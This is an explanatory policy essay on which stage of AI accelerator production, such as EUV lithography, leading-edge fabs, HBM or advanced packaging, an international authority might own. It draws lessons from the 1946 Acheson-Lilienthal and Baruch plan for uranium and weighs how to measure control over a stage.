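# Which stage of AI chip production an international authority should own

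## The stages of making an AI chip and what owning one would mean

International ownership of AI chip production is a hypothetical arrangement in which a treaty body, here called the authority, would own and run one or more stages in making AI accelerators. An AI accelerator is a packaged chip built to train and run AI models. Developers of the largest models link tens or hundreds of thousands of them, so whoever decides how many accelerators exist and where they go has a say in who can build such models. No international body has that power today. The nearest precedent is a 1946 American proposal for an agency that would have owned uranium mines and the plants that turned uranium into bomb material.

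Chips lend themselves to the comparison because they are hard to make and because, at some points in their production, only one, two or three firms in the world can do the work. Such a point is a chokepoint if every route to the finished product also has to pass through it. The easiest way to find the chokepoints is to follow one accelerator from start to finish. Rubin, made by the American company NVIDIA, is a good current example. It brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, which ended on 25 October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

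### From design to server

NVIDIA designs Rubin but leaves every phase of manufacturing to outside suppliers, a strategy it calls "fabless". The company had about 42,000 employees at the end of its 2026 fiscal year, 31,000 of them in research and development, according to NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026). Its engineers produce files that specify where each transistor and wire goes. Sending off the finished files is called tape-out. Rubin had reached that point in 2025, when NVIDIA's finance chief, Colette Kress, told analysts that the platform's chips were "in fab", as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Rubin GPU and Vera CPU taped out* reports. After tape-out, the files are used to make masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip.

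The physical chip begins as a blank wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon 300 millimetres across. Wafer makers grow the silicon as a single large crystal and slice it. The biggest are Shin-Etsu and SUMCO in Japan. Their wafers are used in phones and cars as well as in accelerators, and no one can tell from a blank wafer where it will be used.

The wafer goes next to a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. A leading-edge fab uses the most advanced processes in volume production. In the fab, the wafer goes through the same steps many times. One machine coats it with a light-sensitive film. A lithography tool then projects the pattern of a mask onto the film, one small field at a time, until it has covered the wafer. A chemical developer washes away the film that the light has changed, and an etching machine cuts into the material uncovered there. Other machines fill the cuts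 with metal or insulator and polish the surface flat for the next layer. An advanced chip has dozens of layers, and a wafer spends months in the fab.

A lithography tool prints a chip's pattern and determines how small its features can be. The finest layers require EUV lithography, which uses extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. For coarser layers, fabs use DUV lithography, an older method that uses deep ultraviolet light. The fab carries out all the other steps and has the accumulated skill to run hundreds of them in a row so consistently that a good share of the chips on each wafer work.

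The fab that makes Rubin belongs to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips to other firms' designs. TrendForce, citing Taiwan's *Economic Daily News*, dates the start of volume production to early 2026, on TSMC's 3-nanometre process (the figure names a process generation and no longer measures any part of the chip). The wafer yields logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, and each Rubin has two. A lithography tool can expose only a limited area at a time, and at around 800 square millimetres each die is about as large as that limit allows, according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026). NVIDIA therefore had to join two dies to get more silicon into one accelerator. Together they hold 336 billion transistors.

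Memory comes from different companies and different fabs. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, consists of memory dies stacked vertically, with electrical connections running up through the stack. It sits right beside the logic die and supplies it with data quickly, which matters because a logic die does no work while it waits for data. NVIDIA's technical description of the platform says each Rubin has 288 gigabytes of HBM4, the current generation, and can move 22 terabytes a second to and from it. The more ordinary memory attached to the general-purpose processor next to it manages at most 1.2 terabytes a second, about an eighteenth as much. NVIDIA buys memory from SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and from Micron of the United States, and has been committing to these purchases years ahead. Its supply and capacity commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the three months to late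 October 2026, and Tom's Hardware reports that NVIDIA attributed the increase mainly to multiyear memory contracts.

Advanced packaging joins logic dies and HBM stacks closely enough to work as one chip. A packaging plant mounts them side by side on a base with far finer wiring than a circuit board can carry. NVIDIA uses TSMC's version, CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"). This stage can affect what designers are able to build. Rubin's successor, Rubin Ultra, was rumoured to combine four logic dies and 16 HBM stacks in one package, but TrendForce's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) cites Taiwanese press reports that foundry plans were still based on two logic dies.

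After packaging, contractors test the accelerator and build it into a server. Rubin's main form is the NVL72, a rack in which 72 of the accelerators work as a single machine. Many companies assemble such systems, including Foxconn (also known as Hon Hai), Quanta and Wistron of Taiwan, and Dell and Supermicro of the United States. In a May 2026 press release, NVIDIA (2026) said its partners for the platform included more than 350 factories in 30 countries.

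| Stage | Main firms, late 2026 | Home countries |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator design | NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon; Huawei | United States; China |
| Blank wafers | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO; GlobalWafers; Siltronic | Japan; Taiwan; Germany |
| EUV lithography tools | ASML | Netherlands |
| Leading-edge fabs | TSMC; Samsung; Intel | Taiwan; South Korea; United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung; Micron | South Korea; United States |
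| Advanced packaging | TSMC, ASE; Amkor | Taiwan; United States |
| Testing and server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron; Dell, Supermicro | Taiwan; United States |

The countries given are where the firms have their headquarters, but the plants are often elsewhere. Micron, for example, makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan. This matters for any transfer of ownership, because the government that can give orders to a company may not be the one that can send police to its factories. Chinese firms are also working on several of these stages without EUV tools. SMIC makes logic dies for Huawei with DUV lithography, and the memory maker CXMT has been working on HBM.

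EUV tools, leading-edge fabs, HBM and advanced packaging are the strongest candidates for ownership. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states could enforce an AI agreement, picks out the same four stages. It notes that ASML is the only maker of EUV tools, that three firms make HBM, and that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic and dominates the packaging. The other stages look much less promising. Server assembly is spread over hundreds of factories, and blank wafers are used in every kind of chip, so rationing them would mean rationing all chips. Fairly few firms design AI chips, but a design is information, and an authority that bought NVIDIA would not stop Huawei or Google from designing their own accelerators.

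### Four powers over one fab

Governments already intervene a good deal in this industry, and it is easy to confuse ownership with what they do now. An outside body could have any of four powers over a plant such as a TSMC fab in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, that prints 3-nanometre wafers.

Under an export control, a state forbids certain sales across its borders. The Netherlands could forbid ASML to ship the Tainan fab another EUV tool, or Taiwan could forbid TSMC to ship dies from Tainan to a particular country. The state does not need to set foot in the fab, and it has no say over what the fab makes for permitted customers. The United States has used this power on NVIDIA's products since August 2022, first for two named accelerators and later for anything above set thresholds of processing performance or data speed. By January 2026 the company considered itself "effectively foreclosed"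 from China's market for data-centre computing, its *2026 Annual Report* states. Yet its total revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was 103% higher than a year before. Revenue is not a count of chips, but growth on that scale is hard to square with the idea that the controls held down the number of accelerators in the world. They changed who could buy them. (Controls on tools are different in this respect, since a fab that cannot get machines cannot expand.)

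An export control also lasts only as long as the government that imposed it wants to keep it. In January 2025 the United States published a rule that would have required licences for NVIDIA's data-centre products worldwide. In May it announced that it would rescind the rule.

Monitoring means that an outside body counts and inspects. At Tainan, inspectors would record the wafers that enter and leave, check which masks the fab is using and follow the dies to the packaging plant. Simple counts can reveal discrepancies. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 65 dies of 800 square millimetres, allowing for waste at the round edge, and each Rubin takes two, so 10,000 wafers can yield at most about 325,000 accelerators. If the packaging plant reports many fewer, either the fab had a lot of defective dies or some have gone missing, and the inspectors would ask which.

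*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes much the same routine for data centres, where inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart suggest fabs as one place to start the count, and they think tracking chips from the supply chain onward is more reliable than searching for secret data centres. But an inspector who finds 50,000 dies missing can only report it. TSMC still decides what the fab makes, and governments decide how to respond to a violation.

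A licence lets the fab operate or sell on conditions. A licensing body could, for example, allow Tainan to start no more than 20,000 wafers a month, only for designs on an approved list and with inspectors present. In practice licences go together with the other two powers, because a state forbids something in general and then permits it case by case, and someone has to check that the holder keeps to the terms. In February 2026 the United States licensed NVIDIA to sell small amounts of an older accelerator, the H200, to specific customers in China. Each chip incurs a 25% tariff on entering the United States and has to pass an inspection there before it goes to the customer. When NVIDIA filed its annual report, it had earned nothing under this licence and did not know whether China would let the chips in. A licence can therefore limit what a firm does, but it cannot make a transaction happen,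 because the firm has to want to apply and, in this case, a second government has to agree.

Ownership here means that the authority runs the plant and decides what it makes, so holding a block of TSMC shares would not be enough. The engineers in Tainan would work for the authority, and its managers would decide how many wafers to start each month, whose designs to print and who receives the dies. They could make only phone chips for a year, or shut the fab. The authority would not have to catch a company breaking a rule, because no company with a commercial reason to break it would be running the plant. Some inspection would still be needed, since employees can steal and the state where the plant stands can put pressure on its staff, but the authority would be checking its own operation with full access to the records.

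The authority would also take on everything that TSMC now has to do. If it ran the fab badly, it would ruin wafers, whereas a poor inspectorate would leave the fab running much as before. Owning the Tainan fab would give the authority no power over fabs in South Korea or Arizona that it did not own, or over the suppliers of Tainan's tools, wafers and chemicals.

Most thinking about international control of AI has been about the three lesser powers. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the policies in eight proposals for AI agreements, and their lists include export controls on fab equipment, caps on chip production, fab inspections and chip tracking, but not international ownership of a production stage. Its absence is weak evidence of a lack of interest, since they left out proposals that deal mainly with the design of institutions, where one would expect international ownership to appear.

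An authority that owned every stage would have to take over firms in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States, along with hundreds of assembly plants, and so many governments seem unlikely to agree to that at once. The narrower question is which stage, or which few, an authority should own if it cannot own them all. The stage with the fewest firms is not necessarily the best choice. ASML is the only maker of EUV tools, but those it has already delivered are in its customers' fabs and would keep running under their present owners after the authority bought the company. A packaging plant is much closer to the finished product, and its owner could hold back accelerators within weeks, but it is unclear how long a state outside the arrangement would need to build a packaging plant of its own.

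## Why the 1946 plan would have owned uranium mines and production plants

The Americans who designed the 1946 plan also had to choose between owning an early stage of production and a late one, and they chose both. In January 1946 the Secretary of State, James Byrnes, asked a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior official in his department, to prepare for talks on atomic energy at the new United Nations. Acheson's committee got technical help from a Board of Consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran a government power company, the Tennessee Valley Authority. The board's physicist was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, and Chester Barnard, Harry Winne and Charles Thomas came from industry. The board drafted a plan in about two months, according to Wu's *The Baruch Plan* (1972), a history of the negotiations written for the US Congress. The State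 Department released the plan in March 1946, and it is known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists four earlier proposals, beginning with those of the physicist Niels Bohr in July 1944.

Natural uranium is more than 99% uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction, and about 0.7% uranium-235, which can. In 1946 there were two ways to make bomb material from uranium ore. One method, enrichment, used separation plants such as those at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to sort out the uranium-235. The other used reactors such as those at Hanford, Washington, to turn some of the uranium-238 into plutonium, which also works in a bomb. A chemical plant then extracted the plutonium. The consultants called both products fissionable material. Their Atomic Development Authority would have owned or leased every useful uranium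 deposit and done all the mining. It would also have owned the refineries, stockpiles, separation plants and plutonium reactors.

### Only uranium, and rich ore in few places

The argument starts from physics. Only the very lightest and the very heaviest atomic nuclei can release energy on a large scale. Joining light nuclei takes temperatures of many millions of degrees, as inside the sun, and the consultants did not expect anyone to manage that on earth in the foreseeable future. A heavy nucleus releases neutrons when it splits, and if those neutrons split further nuclei, the reaction keeps itself going. Uranium is the only natural material in which this happens. So nobody could make a bomb without it, and whoever controlled all the uranium would control all the bombs. If clay or iron could have yielded atomic energy, the consultants wrote, protecting the world against its misuse would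 have been vastly harder. (Silicon, which makes up more than a quarter of the earth's crust, is much more like clay in this respect.)

Thorium, a metal slightly more common than uranium, cannot sustain a chain reaction alone, but someone who already has a fair amount of uranium can use that uranium to turn thorium into an atomic explosive. Complete control of uranium would therefore have been enough in principle. The consultants added thorium to the controlled materials because they thought some uranium might escape control, and they wanted a margin for error.

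A scientific committee of the United Nations came to the same view later in the year. The *First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1946) names uranium and thorium as the only known raw materials for nuclear fuel. Most of the committee's information came from the United States, so its agreement was not a very independent check. According to Wu, the Soviet member called the committee's conclusions "hypothetical and conditional" for that reason.

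The consultants relied on geologists' view that high concentrations of uranium occur only under very special conditions, so an authority would have to survey and control a fairly limited area. They knew that small amounts of uranium are spread widely through the earth's crust, and they expected prospectors to find many new sources. Uranium and thorium also had few commercial uses at the time, so the authority would not have had to supply many other users, as it would have if it had taken over the world's copper.

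The same concentration gave countries a reason to compete for ore. In June 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to acquire it jointly. In a memorandum, Lilienthal records talk of a new joint purchasing agreement to replace the wartime ones. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* gives this rivalry as a reason in itself for international ownership. Countries competing for a few rich deposits have reason to hide what they find and to suspect what the others are doing with theirs.

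The consultants put a rough time limit on these premises, asking only for arrangements with a reasonable prospect of remaining valid for "the next decade or two". They thought that if other materials turned out to work as well, adding them to an existing system would be easier than setting up the system had been.

### The "red light"

None of this alone requires an international body to own anything, because each country could have mined its own uranium and run its own reactors under a treaty that banned bombs, with inspectors to check compliance. The consultants spent much of their report explaining why this arrangement would fail.

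The consultants' main reason for international ownership was that peaceful and military work share most of their steps. A reactor run for electricity makes plutonium whether or not the government wants a bomb. An inspector sees the same machines and material either way, but cannot see what the government intends to do with the plutonium. The consultants concluded that no system of inspection could give reasonable security against diversion from such a plant. Inspectors would also have to follow the material through every step, since no single checkpoint was reliable enough.

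The other reasons were about people and politics. The inspectorate would need many experts, but good scientists would not want to spend their careers as policemen. The presence of so many foreigners would be "as obnoxious to Americans as to any others", in a line Wu quotes from the report. Each country would also fear that the others were cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat first.

The plan's solution was to change what counted as a violation. If only the authority may mine uranium, any other uranium mine is a violation, whatever its purpose. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* calls the opening of such a mine a "red light", and other countries can act on it without waiting for evidence that anyone has misused the ore. The report applies the same reasoning to plutonium reactors. If the authority builds and runs them all, anyone else who starts to build one has broken the treaty. Interference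 with one of the authority's own plants would be an equally clear signal.

This argument supports an exclusive right, but does not by itself show that the authority has to do the mining. A treaty that banned all uranium mining would also make any mine a warning sign. In *Atomic Energy Control*, a lecture at Dartmouth College, Barnard (1948) says he at first wanted a similar ban, on all production of fissionable material and all research in the field, but Lilienthal and Thomas talked him out of it. They argued that an authority that only prohibited things would not get much support, whereas one with a constructive job would give people a stake in keeping it. The world wanted reactors and radioactive material for medicine, so someone had to mine the uranium, and if nations were not to do it, the authority had to.

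The consultants also thought that an authority could not police a technology it did not practise. If it only inspected, it would soon fall behind and fail to recognise a new route to a bomb. Designing and running plants itself would keep it ahead and attract the scientists it needed. The authority could also make checking easier, for example by leaving a deposit in the ground because the ore was hard to account for, or by choosing a separation method that was simpler to audit.

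Warning of a violation is useful only if someone acts on it. John Hancock, a banker who was about to join the American delegation's work at the United Nations, doubted that anyone would. He thought Oppenheimer put great faith in a quick American response to a violation. In his *Memorandum of Conversation* of their talk in April 1946, Hancock recalled that Germany and Japan had rearmed before the war while everyone knew what they were doing, and that the other powers had not prepared. He called this the crux of the matter. His objection is fair, and choosing a different stage to own does not answer it, but owning an early stage can give governments more time to decide what to do.

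### Which activities counted as dangerous

The consultants wanted the authority to own only some atomic energy activities. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* sets out the test they used to choose them in its chapter on "safe" and "dangerous" activities. An activity is dangerous if it offers a solution to one of the three major problems of making atomic weapons: supplying raw materials, producing plutonium and uranium-235 in suitable quality and quantity, and using these materials to make weapons. It is dangerous even if the installation would need "subtle alterations" before it offered a solution.

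An activity counts as dangerous under the test if it solves just one of the problems. Mining and production plants therefore both count, even though neither can produce a bomb without the other. The number of producers does not affect the result. Mining was dangerous because it contributed to a weapon, and the scarcity of rich ore only made it easier to control.

| Activity | Who could carry it out | Grounds |
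|---|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | The authority only | Supplies the raw material |
| Enriching uranium-235 | The authority only | Produces fissionable material |
| Running reactors that make plutonium and plants that extract it | The authority only | Produces fissionable material |
| Research and development on atomic explosives | The authority only | Helps to make the weapon |
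| Use of radioactive tracers in medicine and science | Anyone | Cannot contribute to a bomb |
| Small reactors for research, with denatured fuel | Nations and firms, under licence | Too little material, and unsuitable for a bomb |
| Power reactors with denatured fuel | Nations and firms, under licence and some supervision | Diversion would be slow and conspicuous |

Denatured fuel is fissionable material in a form that does not readily explode. For example, uranium-235 mixed with enough uranium-238 can fuel a reactor but not a bomb. A government could undo the mixing, but only with a complicated installation and considerable skill. The consultants estimated that a country that seized the fuel from one denatured power reactor might need two or three years to turn it into a small number of weapons. They did not base the plan on denaturing, and a later clarification of *The Acheson-Lilienthal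 Report* denies that denaturing could make a control system safe by itself.

The consultants rejected a complete monopoly for practical reasons. They thought it would disrupt industrial practice in the United States and elsewhere, be irksome to live under, and lose the scheme support that it needed for its security purposes. It would even bring back, in a milder form, the suspicion and deceit they expected from inspection. They also wanted plenty of scientists outside the authority, partly to keep those inside from becoming an inbred bureaucracy.

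The part of the industry left open to nations was large, but it depended on the part reserved for the authority. Safe reactors would have run on material that only dangerous ones could make. For every kilowatt from a safe reactor, the authority's own plants would have had to generate about one more, so the authority would have produced roughly half of all atomic power. It would also have owned the fuel that nations used, leasing it to them, and could have set conditions on its use. Owning two early stages would thus have given the authority leverage over later stages that it did not own.

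### Why both the mine and the plant

The consultants' reasoning rules out two narrower plans, though they did not address both in one place. The first would have the authority own every uranium mine and nothing else, on the theory that nobody can make a bomb without uranium. The second would have it own every separation plant and plutonium reactor but no mines, on the theory that ore is harmless until someone processes it.

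If the authority owned only the mines, it would have to sell uranium to countries that wanted it for their own power reactors. It would then have to track the plutonium in plants it did not own, which was the kind of inspection the consultants had judged hopeless. If it refused to sell, it would have the purely negative role that Lilienthal and Thomas had warned against.

If the authority owned only the plants, countries could lawfully mine and store as much ore as they liked, and the race for deposits would go on. A government that then decided to build a bomb would already have years' worth of ore and could build its plant in secret. Other countries would get their first warning when they discovered the plant. Wu notes that a violation at the mining stage comes early enough for other countries to respond before a weapon exists.

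Owning both would also have made secret work harder to hide. A violator would have to find ore, mine it, refine it, build a plant, supply it with a great deal of power and then make a weapon, and each step would be illegal. The consultants thought that camouflage might hide any single part, but that the whole effort "from the mine to the bomb" was so vast that it should be impossible to conceal. They gave no figures, but if a hidden mine, refinery and plant each had an independent, even chance of escaping notice, all three would escape notice one time in eight. Barnard listed what observers could look for at the production stage: huge plants, heavy use of electricity, radioactive dust and, with plutonium, immense quantities of heat.

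Owning the mines would have given the authority the earliest warning and title to the uranium from the start. The authority would also have owned the production plants, which were harder to hide than mines and closer to a finished weapon. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* says that such plants may be the most dangerous operations of all. The consultants hoped that control of raw materials and fissionable products would become so complete that the authority would not need elaborate inspection elsewhere.

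A country could seize any of the authority's plants on its soil, a weakness that mines had to a much smaller degree. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations, warned in his speech there that a government that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. A country starting from nothing would need several years, so building plants on a potential violator's soil would have given it a short cut. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), like the consultants' report, proposed spreading plants and stockpiles around the world so that no country would gain much of an advantage by seizing those within its reach. Baruch himself added swift punishment, with no veto in the Security Council.

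In 1946, an international authority would have had hardly anything to take over. Oppenheimer told Hancock that the problem was easier because there were "no vested interests outside of our own". The large plants all belonged to the US government, which was proposing the transfer.

### From owning mines to "dominion"

Baruch presented the American proposal on 14 June 1946, three months after the consultants had finished. He kept most of their scheme but was less definite about mines. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* requires the authority to own useful deposits or control them under leases, and gives it "all the actual mining operations". Baruch spoke of "various forms of ownership, dominion, licenses, operation, inspection, research, and management". The authority would bring uranium and thorium supplies "under its dominion", but the exact form of control for each type of deposit would depend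 on geology, mining, refining and economics.

He showed no such flexibility about the plants. The authority was to have complete managerial control over the production of fissionable material and had to own the product. The text in *Evatt to Chifley and Makin* (1946), a cable that Australia's foreign minister sent home that day, is more explicit than some later copies, adding that the authority should "control and operate" all plants that produced fissionable material in dangerous quantities.

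One likely reason for the difference is that uranium is often mined with other metals. The consultants expected the authority to sell vanadium and radium as by-products. In South Africa the uranium is in the gold ore, so an authority that insisted on owning every source would have had to go into the gold business. Baruch also wanted to interfere as little as possible with private and corporate arrangements. His delegation was mostly bankers but included a mining engineer, Fred Searls. It would have been natural for Searls to raise the problem, but it is uncertain how far he was responsible for the softer wording.

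The talks in the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission moved further in this direction. The commission's first report to the Security Council (United Nations, 1946) has a chapter on safeguards against the diversion of uranium and thorium from "declared mines and mills". The wording suggests that the commission at least allowed for mines the agency did not own, whose operators would report them to it. In early 1948, Barnard described the American plan as control of all uranium and thorium "from the time that it is mined", through ownership or any other equally complete method. On that description, a state or a company could own the deposit, and the authority's control would begin when the ore was mined. The authority would still fully own the production plants and the fissionable material in them.

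Letting companies run uranium mines and sell the ore to the authority weakened the warning signal, because a mine's existence was no longer evidence of a violation. Inspectors would have to know how much ore each lawful mine produced and check that it handed over all of it, the kind of task the consultants had warned against. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argues that an illegal mine is much easier to detect than cheating inside a lawful one. Baruch still called tight control of raw materials a keystone of the plan, but allowing private mining made the warning signal at the production plants more important.

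The Soviet Union objected that international ownership would intrude on its sovereignty and economy, through a body in which the United States and its friends would hold a majority. It proposed first banning atomic weapons and destroying existing ones under a convention, then setting up a system of supervision.

Ten of the commission's twelve members approved its first report in December 1946, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The second report, in September 1947, also received ten votes, but this time the Soviet Union voted against it. By May 1948 the commission was reporting a deadlock. The General Assembly endorsed the majority plan that autumn by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, but the vote did not bind any country. The authority was never tested in practice, so only the premises behind it can be compared with later events.

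### How the premises held up

The consultants' physics proved largely correct. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, releasing energy from light nuclei much sooner than they had thought possible, but the bomb needed an ordinary atomic bomb to set it off. Uranium therefore remained indispensable, and every nuclear weapon built so far has started from it.

The premise about rich ore held up much less well. In 1945 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the government's scientific advisers, had estimated that the Soviet Union could have a bomb in three to four years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought twenty years much likelier, as Wu recounts. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, with uranium from Central Asia and from mines in Czechoslovakia and eastern Germany. The US government offered guaranteed prices and bonuses for new finds,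 and prospectors found so much uranium in the American West that by the late 1950s the government was limiting its purchases. South Africa extracted uranium from the ore and waste of its gold mines. The consultants had expected new discoveries, but they had also expected surveys to rule places out and shrink the area that needed watching, which instead grew.

Even a small leak from the mines could have supplied a bomb. A simple bomb needs roughly 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90% uranium-235. To make that much, a plant that leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in its waste needs about five and a half tonnes of natural uranium. World mines have lately produced more than 50,000 tonnes a year, so an authority that lost track of just one part in ten thousand would still have missed about enough for one bomb each year. It is hard to imagine tracking uranium that accurately at a mine, where even the operator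 knows only roughly how much metal is in the rock. Controlling ore could have limited the size of an arsenal, but it could hardly have ruled out a first weapon.

Technology also made the production stage harder to control, a danger the consultants had foreseen. The separation plants at Oak Ridge were enormous and used vast amounts of power. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* says that this would quite probably always be true, but that it was "not a law of nature". One of the plants, which forced uranium gas through porous barriers thousands of times, had a main building half a mile long. The gas centrifuge does the same job by spinning the gas in a fast, narrow cylinder, so that the heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall. It needs roughly a fiftieth of the electricity for the same enrichment. A centrifuge plant that can produce material for one bomb a year fits into an ordinary industrial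 building and gives off little heat. The Soviet Union had a pilot centrifuge plant running by 1957 and an industrial-scale one by the early 1960s, within the "decade or two" for which the consultants had hoped their boundaries would last.

Centrifuges then spread to countries with much less industry. Pakistan built its plant in the 1970s and 1980s using designs that the engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan had taken from the Netherlands, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Iran put one of its plants inside a mountain at Fordow, where neither its size nor its power use revealed it. The United States, Britain and France still made Fordow public in 2009, before it had begun to enrich uranium. Foreign enrichment plants had become much harder to detect from outside, but intelligence agencies could still find one by means that had little to do with the heat and electricity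 on Barnard's list.

The centrifuge also undermined part of the line between safe and dangerous activities. Modern reactor fuel, at 3 to 5% uranium-235, is much like the denatured uranium that the consultants would have leased to nations. Enriching natural uranium to that level takes most of the work of reaching bomb grade, so a country with centrifuges and a stock of fuel has less than half the work left. Denaturing plutonium proved even less effective. The United States exploded a device with plutonium from civilian-type fuel in 1962, and Baruch had already remarked that the public seemed to have overestimated denaturing as a safety measure. The consultants had allowed for such changes, insisting that the line would not stay fixed and that an agency unable to redraw it would deserve no confidence.

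The 1946 planners' verdict on inspection now looks too harsh. As a history from Y-12, one of the original Oak Ridge plants, points out, the International Atomic Energy Agency uses the methods they rejected. Its inspectors check plants that remain in national hands. They missed Iraq's secret programme before 1991, and they could not stop North Korea from leaving the treaty and building bombs. But nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than could have made them, and inspection deserves some of the credit, along with alliances and the cost of a weapons programme. Under the agency's standard agreements, full safeguards also start later in the supply chain than either Baruch or Barnard wanted. They do not apply to mines or ore concentrate, but start when the uranium is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment, when there are fewer places to watch and operators can measure the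 material properly.

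## How to measure control over a stage and the difficulty of transferring it

A stage of chip production could disappoint as uranium mining did, by spreading to more places than expected or by proving hard to measure, however few firms perform it today. Control here means how far the owner of a stage can limit, direct and count the accelerators made in the world. Five questions help to judge it:

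- Can anyone make usable accelerators without the stage?
- What share of the world's capacity would the authority hold?
- How soon would a restriction reduce the supply of accelerators?
- Does the stage serve AI chips alone, or phones and cars too?
- Can its owner count accelerators and tell them from other chips?

### What gives an owner control

A bypass is a route around a controlled stage. It usually yields a slower or more expensive accelerator, which may still be good enough. Huawei, China's leading designer of accelerators, is short of HBM. The research institute Epoch AI thinks that Huawei therefore built one of its 2026 models, the Ascend 950PR, around memory closer to the kind found in phones. The 950PR moves data to and from its memory only half as fast as the company's best chip of 2025. That is a serious handicap for generating a language model's answer, because the chip has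 to read through the model again and again. It matters less for processing the question, which is the job Huawei designed the 950PR to do. So a bypass can meet part of the demand for a stage without replacing it everywhere.

If the authority wants to put pressure on a particular country, the last few per cent of capacity matter a great deal. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, argue that a country facing a supplier with 95% of an input has almost no alternative, while at 85% it has real options. They think a rival with 10% of the market is enough to let a medium-sized economy withstand much of the pressure. Their main example is financial services, where a rival payment network can take on new customers fairly easily. A rival fab that is already full cannot take on new customers, so a share of 85% may give more leverage in chipmaking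 than in banking. If the authority instead wants to limit world output, a share of 85% lets it cut output by at most 85%, and the other producers can then expand.

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which squares each firm's percentage share of a market and adds up the results, so that a monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would be just as concentrated. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper on concentration in the AI supply chain, Akimitsu (2026) puts HBM at 4,174, equivalent to about 2.4 equal firms, and EUV tools at practically 10,000. These scores indicate how many owners the authority would have to deal with, but not how much it would control afterwards, since an authority that bought all three big HBM makers would also hold nearly the whole market.

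A restriction on one stage reduces the supply of finished chips only after the chips already past that stage run out. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports JP Morgan estimates that going from a new wafer to a packaged accelerator takes about eight months at SMIC and about three months for similar processes at TSMC. If the authority stopped new wafers at TSMC, accelerators would keep arriving for about three months. Stockpiles can make the delay much longer. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* cites an analysts' estimate that Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million logic dies made at TSMC. Huawei's 910C uses two dies, so at that rate the stockpile would be enough for about 1.45 million accelerators, or nearly two years' output at the pace the same analysts projected for 2025.

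Restricting a stage does more harm if that stage also serves phones and cars. In *How to Fight an Economic War*, an essay on sanctions and export controls, Fishman (2026) calls a market a true chokepoint only if its holder can inflict much more harm than it suffers. His example is China's rare earths, metals used in strong magnets. China earned about $3.4 billion from exporting them in 2024, but researchers at the US Geological Survey estimated that losing 30% of the supply of just one, neodymium, would cost the American economy more than $600 billion. An authority that withheld a stage serving all advanced chips would harm phone buyers and carmakers, including those in its own member states. It could avoid this by running the plant itself and continuing to make the products for phones and cars. A toolmaker can't separate the uses this way, because a tool that can print phone chips can also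 print accelerators.

Chips are harder to count than some weapons. A 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let inspectors weigh, and sometimes x-ray, vehicles leaving a missile factory if they were big enough to hold a missile. A chip's function is hard to tell from the outside, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that would halt the most advanced AI development. They think inspectors could still identify today's AI chips by features such as their large amount of HBM and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. The operator of a packaging plant handles these parts directly, while the operator of a tool factory never sees a chip. The number of plants is manageable, as Scher and Thiergart put the fabs that matter for AI chips at fewer than 20.

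### Handover and replication

"Hard to transfer" can refer to handover, which means moving a working stage to the authority with its staff, know-how and suppliers, or to replication, which means a state outside the authority building its own version. A stage that is hard to hand over is a worse candidate, because the authority may end up with a plant that does not work. Difficulty of replication makes a stage a better candidate, because the authority's control will last.

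Some products can be replicated much faster than others. According to Fishman, the United States imported about three-quarters of its medical masks from China at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. American factories quadrupled their output of N95 masks within a year of the outbreak, so China's dominance gave it little lasting power. A typical rare-earth mining project, by contrast, takes nine years to start producing, and chipmaking looks slower still. New semiconductor processes have historically taken decades to mature, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. A state copying an existing process could move faster, but it would find it hard to do so in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that covert fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today because the fabs required are too large and complex.

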